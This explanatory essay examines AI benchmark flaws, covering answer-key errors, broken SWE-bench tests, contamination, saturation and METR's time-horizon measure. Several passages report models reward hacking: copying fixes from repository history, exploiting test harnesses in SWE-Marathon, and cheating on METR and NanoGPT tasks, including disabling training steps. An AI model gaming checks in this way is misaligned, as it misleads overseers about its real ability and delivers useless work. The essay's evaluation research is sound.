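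The last step is to measure how well people do on the questions. The institute has to decide whether to test experts or novices, how long to give them, whether they may search the web and how to pay them. When it paid people for each answer plus a bonus for each correct one, some quickly typed a wrong answer to any question that looked too hard. A low human score, such as the experts' 38% on the institute's biology questions, could therefore come from difficult questions, errors in the guidance or people giving up.

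None of the five steps discards questions that models answer correctly, so the method shouldn't concentrate errors the way Humanity's Last Exam did. But because the questions are private, outsiders can't measure how many errors remain.

### Using experts to confirm the answer

*GPQA* (2023) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To check the answer key and measure the difficulty, Rein and colleagues had other experts in the same field answer each question, then had skilled people from other fields try it with full access to the web. The experts got 65% right. The others got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

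This gap is good evidence that the questions test specialist knowledge. For the stricter "Diamond" set of 198 questions, Rein and colleagues kept those that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. This filter would usually remove a question with a wrong answer key, because at least one expert's answer would differ from the key.

Suppose that 15% of the questions in a set have wrong answer keys, and that an independent expert's answer matches the key on 70% of the sound questions but only 10% of the faulty ones. If the designers keep only the questions where the expert agrees with the key, the share of wrong keys falls to about 2.5%. But they also lose 30% of the sound questions, probably including many of the hardest. Requiring experts to agree also makes it hard to include knowledge that only one person has, which is part of what Humanity's Last Exam was meant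 to test.

OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (2025) limits the effect of a single mistake in the answer key by splitting the marks for each research task. Scientists wrote these open-ended tasks, each with a 10-point rubric, and a model needs at least 7 points to pass. If one point in the rubric is wrong, an excellent answer can still get 9, whereas the same mistake in the key to a short-answer question would cause a correct answer to get no marks. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the test's short-answer questions, which are in the style of science olympiads, but only 25% on the research tasks.

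A detailed rubric also gives reviewers more to check, and FrontierScience uses a model to mark answers. OpenAI discarded some tasks that its own models had answered correctly, so the benchmark may have the same filtering effect as Humanity's Last Exam and may be slightly harder for OpenAI's models than for others.

### Why there are so few good checks

The most obvious limit is reviewers' time. Spending five minutes on each of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter for Humanity's Last Exam would take about 1,100 hours. Solving each one properly, at two hours per question, would take 26,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 13 people. The entire $500,000 prize fund would have paid those reviewers only about $19 an hour. The organisers spent the money on new questions instead, which gave them a large and varied exam but left much of the checking to others.

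More money would not fully solve the problem, because some subjects have few experts. In a field as narrow as the laboratory virology covered by the Virology Capabilities Test, a second qualified reviewer may be hard to find, let alone a third to settle a disagreement. Experts also make mistakes when they mark answers. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend having several experts mark the same answers, but they note that a disagreement may result from either poor guidance or a poor grader.

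Keeping questions private makes them even harder to check. Humanity's Last Exam is public, so FutureHouse and Alibaba could examine it without the organisers' help, but developers can also train on its questions. Epoch has released only 12 FrontierMath problems, which gives some protection against contamination. But this meant Epoch had to find most of the errors itself, and many of the scores it published in the meantime were too low. A compromise would be to let independent reviewers see the private questions under a confidentiality agreement.

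Organisations that make tests may have other interests. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so OpenAI could in principle prepare its models for those problems when its competitors can't. Scale AI helps make tests and also supplies training data to AI developers. A company in this position learns which kinds of question models fail, and could sell developers practice material of the same kind. Scores would then rise even if no test questions leaked, and a search for copied questions in the training data would find none.

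## SWE-bench: how a coding test made from real software lost its value

Programming tests seem to need fewer experts to check answers, because a computer can run the code to check whether it works. SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed, so each one comes with a known solution and automatic tests. It became a standard benchmark for new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark's main version because of faulty tests and contamination, and five months later it withdrew support for the replacement.

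### From a repaired fault to a task

Many programmers develop software publicly on the website GitHub. Users report faults or ask for features in "issues", and programmers propose code changes in "pull requests", which often include new tests to show that the changes work.

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

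OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from SymPy, an algebra library. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, because it used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The model gets this report and a copy of SymPy from before the fix. It has to find the function among thousands of files, work out why `kern` has no value, and edit the code.

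The harness then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. One checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression for the input in the report. Others check that the edit hasn't broken anything else, and the median SWE-bench task has 51 of these. The model gets credit only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It could not explore the code or run anything. Search software picked out some files, and Claude 2 had to write its change in a single reply. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that needed editing, it resolved 4.8%. Better harnesses accounted for some of the later progress. On an easier set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one.

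### The human-checked set

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its own risk assessments but found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, the model received a bug report that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The hidden test passed only if the program displayed a warning with the exact wording the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 software developers and had three of them review each of 1,699 tasks. It discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw. This eliminated 68% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI released 500 of these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

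GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original. Verified has fewer long tasks, which explains part of the difference. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible ones. By early 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, and progress had slowed to six percentage points in six months.

### What OpenAI found in the remaining failures

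OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common problem, found in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was tests that accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things missing from the task description. One SymPy pull request had fixed three bugs, but the task description included only the last. Models often fixed that bug correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

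These percentages amount to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500. If a model could pass those 82 only by having seen the solutions, and the other 418 were sound, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%. The best model's score was within three points of that.

The true limit could be higher, because some flawed tasks are very difficult rather than impossible. For example, a model might guess a function's name from the way the project names others. The limit could also be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and o3 may have relied on memory for some of them. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed. Flawed tasks are concentrated among those, much as wrong answer keys were in Humanity's Last Exam.

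A score near the limit doesn't mean that a model has solved nearly all the sound tasks. Suppose two models each solve 400 tasks. If all of the first model's 400 are sound, it has solved 96% of the 418 sound tasks. If 31 of the second model's 400 are flawed, it has solved only 88%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible, and so suspected contamination.

### Evidence that models had seen the answers

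One of those tasks involved Django, a set of tools for building websites. The tests needed a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified to look for contamination more widely, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original repair for one task after seeing a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another task word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and repair when given only the task's ID.

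GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The Gemini example is particularly convincing because an ID contains so little information. Together, the examples show that models from three developers were trained on at least some of the solutions.

OpenAI says that models do better on tasks they have seen, but it doesn't estimate how much this raised the scores. One way to measure the effect is to compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. Jimenez and colleagues compared scores on tasks from before 2023 with scores on later ones and found little difference for most of the models they tested. This comparison is no longer possible with SWE-bench Verified, because all of its tasks predate the training cutoffs of current models.

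### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Scale AI released 731 of the tasks and kept 858 private to check for overfitting later. The remaining 276 use private code bought from startups.

The public tasks come from projects with "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected these licences to discourage AI companies from training on the code, though they don't prevent it. They also tried to correct the flaws in earlier tests by having people list the requirements for each task and, where necessary, name the functions that the tests would call.

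GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the startups' tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code. Contamination of the public tasks could also have contributed, and the two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews led to a count of 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so there could be more.

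Many of the faults resembled those in Verified, despite the extra requirements people had written. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tests were too lenient and passed incomplete repairs, so errors could raise or lower scores.

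By OpenAI's count, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of the increase may come from changes in how testers ran the models, since Deng and colleagues' table already lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.6%.

The 80.3% is also surprisingly high for a test with so many broken tasks. In about 30 of the tasks the agents counted, the main problem was lenient tests. If no model could honestly pass the other 170, the highest possible score would be about 77%, so the best model must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have guessed or remembered the missing details, or OpenAI may have classified some tasks as broken that a good programmer could solve.

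### Other criticism of Pro

The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its coding index in mid-June, before OpenAI's announcement, because models had copied repairs from the projects' records of past changes. This kind of cheating doesn't depend on training data, and testers can prevent it. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch deletes the records of later changes and blocks internet access when it runs that benchmark.

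Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, had criticised Pro in May. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) reports that Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations on each task three times. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's tests wrongly passed or failed about a third of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed.

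Datacurve and OpenAI both had something to gain from Pro's decline. In Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When DeepSWE replaced Pro, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. But anyone can inspect Pro's public tasks for tests that contradict their own instructions, and such tests are faulty regardless of who reports them.

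Some developers repaired Pro instead of dropping it. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a model for scientific work, still includes Pro results from August. The model's developers changed the official test software so that agents couldn't find answers in the records. Their scores should be more trustworthy, but they aren't strictly comparable with scores from the original software.

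### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how 60 text-based benchmarks aged. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level that seems achievable. To measure this, they compare the best score with the fifth best. For a benchmark with *n* questions, the uncertainty in a score *s* is:

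standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / √*n*)

They combine the standard errors of the two scores by squaring them, adding them and taking the square root. Then:

*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / combined standard error

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the best score was 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. The combined standard error is 3.4 points, so *R* is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92.

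| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 | 0.22 |

Akhtar and colleagues count an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. That count depends heavily on the formula, which uses the square root of *n* where the usual standard error uses *n*, so it treats 500 questions as if they were about 22. They did this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the index for MATH-500 would be about 0.14, which is low. When they applied the usual formula to all the benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category.

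The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. The top models on LiveBench were almost tied at about 79%, so they may have been stuck at the same level. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, but LiveBench still counts towards the 29.

A benchmark can have a low index and still be flawed. Humanity's Last Exam has errors in its answer key but still separates the leading models well, and Pro produced widely spread scores despite its broken tasks.

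Expert-created benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age. The evidence is only suggestive, because crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. SWE-bench Verified falls in between, because experts screened its tasks but programmers wrote each test to check one particular repair, not to judge other people's solutions.

Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that privacy doesn't help. Even a private test will become saturated if models really improve. Privacy mainly protects against contamination, which the saturation index doesn't measure.

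### What the remedies cost

Private tests keep their tasks fixed, so scores from different years remain comparable. But only models the owner agrees to test can be compared, and outsiders can't look for broken tasks. Pro's private tasks could also help detect contamination. They resemble the public ones but come from different projects, so a model that did much better on the public tasks would probably have seen some of the solutions.

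Another approach is to keep replacing old tasks. Jimenez and colleagues designed SWE-bench with this in mind, since their method could automatically collect issues newer than a model's training data. But a higher score in September than in March might then mean only that the new tasks were easier. Testers can check this by running older models on the new tasks, if those models are still available. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench show that replacing tasks doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will keep separating the best models. New tasks from pull requests would also probably have the same kinds of faulty tests.

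Audits address the faulty tests directly and seem nearly essential for coding benchmarks, but they take a lot of work. OpenAI's engineers did at least 828 reviews for Verified and about 1,430 for Pro. AI agents can do some of this work more cheaply, though they missed problems that the engineers found. If an audit only removes tasks, testers can recalculate old scores from the results for each task, but if it changes the instructions or tests, they have to run the models again.

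Removing a few tasks usually affects scores less than changing the harness. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of Verified's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, and calculates that this would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points. When Epoch upgraded its harness in February 2026, scores rose so much that it reran key models and removed the earlier results from its main graph. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center uses the same harness for every model on Pro, which avoids one source of inconsistency.

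OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models. Datacurve did this for DeepSWE, commissioning 113 tasks that had no published solution to copy, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). Such tasks are expensive, so benchmarks tend to have few of them. GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE, 16 points ahead of its closest competitor. With 113 tasks, the usual standard error for a score of 70% is about 4 points, so that lead is probably real, but a lead of 5 points could easily be chance.

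*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long tasks, and the best agents solve fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to exploit the test environment or the automatic checks instead of doing the work. With so few tasks, each success adds 5 percentage points to a model's score, and the standard error at a score of 30% is about 10 points. The benchmark can therefore show that these tasks are still hard, but it can't reliably rank agents with similar scores.

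## METR's time horizon: ability measured by how long a task takes a person

A score of 70% on DeepSWE or 30% on SWE-Marathon depends on which tasks the designers chose, so we can't infer from either score how big a job a model can handle. METR instead expresses its results in human working time. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours. METR's estimates rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025.

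These figures are easier to grasp than points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but they are also easy to misread. A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish much sooner. METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a program can mark, so the horizon doesn't show that the model can do half of whatever an employee does in an afternoon.

### From human times to a curve

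Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on three sets of tasks: machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench), a larger set of mostly software tasks (HCAST), and 66 new, shorter tasks. Marcus describes one of the longest tasks overall in *The latest AI scaling graph*. The programmer has to match payments that arrive from different time zones in different currencies, without processing any payment twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and people took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

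METR then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve can be written as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. Epoch AI uses the same kind of formula for its index, but with benchmark difficulty in place of task length. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from 10 minutes to 20 reduces the odds of success by the same proportion as going from 5 hours to 10.

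One advantage of the time horizon over an ordinary percentage score is that adding a hundred very easy tasks would raise a model's average but hardly move the point where its curve crosses 50%.

### Why reliability shortens the horizon

METR's original set of tasks gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. At 80% success its horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points are enough to recover the slope. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so:

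ln 4 = *β* × log₂(289 / 27)

1.386 = *β* × 3.42

*β* ≈ 0.41

Each time a task doubles in length, the odds that Opus 4.5 succeeds therefore fall by about a third. To get from even odds to odds of 4 to 1, we have to halve the length of the task more than three times. The same curve gives these horizons for other success rates:

| Success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
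| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since a single curve has to fit tasks that range from seconds to days and may fit poorly at the ends. But the general pattern matters to anyone who wants to give a model work without checking the results. A model that can do half of the five-hour tasks may fail one in five half-hour tasks.

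The slope is shallow because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. Some tasks take people days because there is a lot of code to write, which a model can do quickly. Others take people 20 minutes but depend on something the model is bad at. If human time predicted difficulty very well, the curve would be much steeper. With a slope of 2, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 would be about three hours.

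For the same reason, a 50% success rate on five-hour tasks doesn't mean retrying a failed task has an even chance of working. The model might succeed every time on half the tasks and never on the other half. A user would then gain more from learning which tasks the model can do than from retrying the ones it failed.

The Decoder reports that Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Its advantage was mainly on longer tasks. Progress can therefore look fast or slow depending on which success rate we use.

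### Running out of long tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of eight-hour tasks from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more.

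The larger set gave a more precise estimate for Opus 4.5. The estimate rose from 289 minutes to 320, and its confidence interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729, which is still wide.

The other models had not changed either, but some of their estimates did. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

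METR changed its test software at the same time. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 with the new software, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. These differences are within the margins of error, and METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and to chance.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that this uncertainty makes it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

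A simplified example shows how much a few tasks can matter. Suppose only five tasks are hard enough to test a model, each takes a person 20 hours, and the slope is 0.4. If the model solves two of the five, its horizon is about 10 hours. If it solves three, the horizon is about 40 hours, and if it solves four, about 220. If it solves all five, the horizon has no upper limit. METR's estimates use the other tasks as well, so they shouldn't jump quite this much, but easy tasks that every model solves don't help locate where a strong model starts to fail.

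### How cheating changes the estimate

A model's time horizon can also depend heavily on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheats. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in summer 2026, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on the scoring method. The lowest figure would mean that Sol was no better than Opus 4.6, and the highest that it could do nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

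Cheating here means getting a passing mark without doing the task, for example by exploiting a mistake in the program that does the marking. Researchers often call this reward hacking. To see its effect, suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. With a slope of 0.4 again, these are the results:

| How testers treat cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
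|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40% | 10 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 57% | 33 hours |
| As success | 70% | 87 hours |

Counting cheating as failure is the best guide to whether a user would get working software. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of software skill, although finding a flaw in the marking program is a separate skill that matters for security.

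Testers can fix a flawed task and run it again. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and altered 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. But newer models can find flaws that earlier ones missed, and testers count any cheating they don't notice as success.

A high rate of cheating is also a finding about Sol's propensities, like the rate at which it went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's own test. Any single time horizon for Sol would combine its ability to do software tasks with its tendency to cheat on them.

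### Measuring improvement in dollars

In July 2026, METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", a measure that doesn't require tasks with a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR compares how much a person and a model each have to spend to make the same improvement to something. The model is usually cheaper at small budgets, and the person at large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two cost the same.

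METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods suggested that a person needs about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, or about $2,500 of labor at $150 an hour.

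Each AI model could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Models also cheated here, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end, which gave good times but would have been useless in practice.

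Since contestants can always try to save another second, a strong model is less likely to reach the limit of what the test can measure. But METR has so far applied the measure to only one project, which people had already put an estimated $250,000 worth of effort into improving. A model might do better on code that nobody had optimised. METR also tested models working alone, whereas researchers normally use them as assistants.

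### The update of November 2026

METR updated its time horizon work on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new suite, TH2, adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended tasks.

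The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. In January, the estimates were 4.3 months (131 days) for models since 2023 and 2.9 months (89 days) for models since 2024. The new figure lies between the two and comes from different tasks, so it is not good evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down. It does suggest that the rapid growth was not just a product of the old tasks.

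With tasks this long, METR has to rely more on estimates of how long people would take. Having three people each do a 200-hour task would cost $90,000 at $150 an hour, and many skilled people would not be free for five weeks. If the estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, a model's horizon could also come out at double its true length, which is equivalent to 3.6 months of progress. Overestimating every task by the same proportion would not change the doubling time, but progress would look faster than it was if the overestimates grew with task length.

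#### Tasks that need judgment

Models did worse at work that needs judgment than at coding. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. This works well for code and mathematics because a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where results may take months and people may still disagree about them.

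In one of METR's judgment tasks, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers marked. The researchers are well placed to judge these designs because the task is close to their own work.

METR employees' verdict on AI-designed evaluations is less clear than some coverage suggests. Newsroom America reports that they did not consider a single one useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both could be true if the bar was lower than what METR would need before using an evaluation itself, or if the two statements refer to different sets of models. Either way, models have improved at designing evaluations, but there is no good evidence yet that they can replace the people who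 do it. Models may be better at checking tests than at designing useful ones, since AI-assisted review found errors in FrontierMath that human reviewers had missed.

Verdicts in words also can't be used to calculate a doubling time, because nobody can say how many months of progress separate "clearly below" from "borderline above", or whether the next step will be as large. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

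### Objections to the tasks and the people

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we learn "almost nothing" from the original measure about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or become dangerous, partly because the tasks are unrealistic. METR's paper had already listed ways they differ from real work. A program has to be able to grade every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. The model doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource well, and few penalize it for a mistake along the way.

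These differences mostly make the tasks easier than real work, as METR acknowledged. An engineer who deletes a customer's database can't just try again, whereas a model in a test often can. Lee adds that people's goals at work may change during a project. So a five-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean a five-hour horizon in an office. The open-ended tasks in the November update partly address this objection, and the weaker results on judgment suggest it was fair.

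Witkin's other main complaint is that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own circle. This is a serious problem for the length of the horizon, because if those people took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. It matters less for the trend, because doubling all the times would not change the growth rate. That rate would be wrong only if the bias differed between short and long tasks. This is possible, since very few people attempted the long ones and METR estimated most of the completion times.

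In 2025, Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks but thought it was a mistake to treat human time as a measure of difficulty. The shallow slope for Opus 4.5 partly supports him, because the success rate would fall much more sharply as tasks got longer if human time were an excellent measure of difficulty for models. But the rate does fall, so human time still has some predictive value. On balance, Witkin's "almost nothing" goes too far. METR's results are good evidence that models have become much better at well-defined software tasks, but much weaker evidence about how much of a person's job they could do.

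### OpenAI's records of its own research

Workplace records avoid the problem of artificial tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) tracks how often coding agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI publishes more of this evidence than Anthropic does. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

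The results vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

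Because of these differences, a change in what researchers ask for can change the average success rate. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If three quarters were monitoring, they would succeed about 66% of the time without having improved. Researchers may also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. METR's measurements don't have this problem because its tasks are fixed.

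The records also depend on what counts as success. OpenAI says its November figures count tasks that agents complete on their own. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so their success rates should not be compared.

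### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares company records with forecasts derived from METR's measure. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. At Google, he puts the figure at about nine minutes. He says the forecasts are 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

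The forecasts in this comparison are calculated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on the assumption that every five points doubles the time horizon. They are not METR's own measurements. Naam cites a measured 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI, even though OpenAI's agents in October were newer. So the gap is large even without the forecasts, though they make it look larger.

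Part of the gap comes from how METR and OpenAI count human time. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer who is new to the problem. A specialist who already knows the code can be much faster, and Naam mentions estimates of up to ten times. If OpenAI's times reflect how quickly its own researchers would work, a three-hour task by METR's measure might be an 18-minute task by OpenAI's. Even a tenfold difference would leave Naam's gaps at a factor of three or four. Unclear requests, hidden dependencies on other work and the need for judgment could plausibly account for the rest.

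Naam's finding of slow growth seems to conflict with OpenAI's report that success rates doubled or more. A rough calculation suggests that both can be right. We can treat the two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and the four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours long, then draw METR's kind of curve through the two success rates for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 |
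| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubles in seven months. This is a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly changes, because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern, setting a record at 50% without improving at 80%. With only two data points for each month, the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond the data, and the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck.

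Which horizon matters more depends on how much work it takes to check the agent's output. A researcher who can quickly tell whether an agent's experiment worked can tolerate many failures. The median researcher in OpenAI's survey would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months, although those agents failed more than half of the longer tasks. Someone who has to read every line before trusting the result would gain much less, and would be right to use the 80% horizon or a stricter one.

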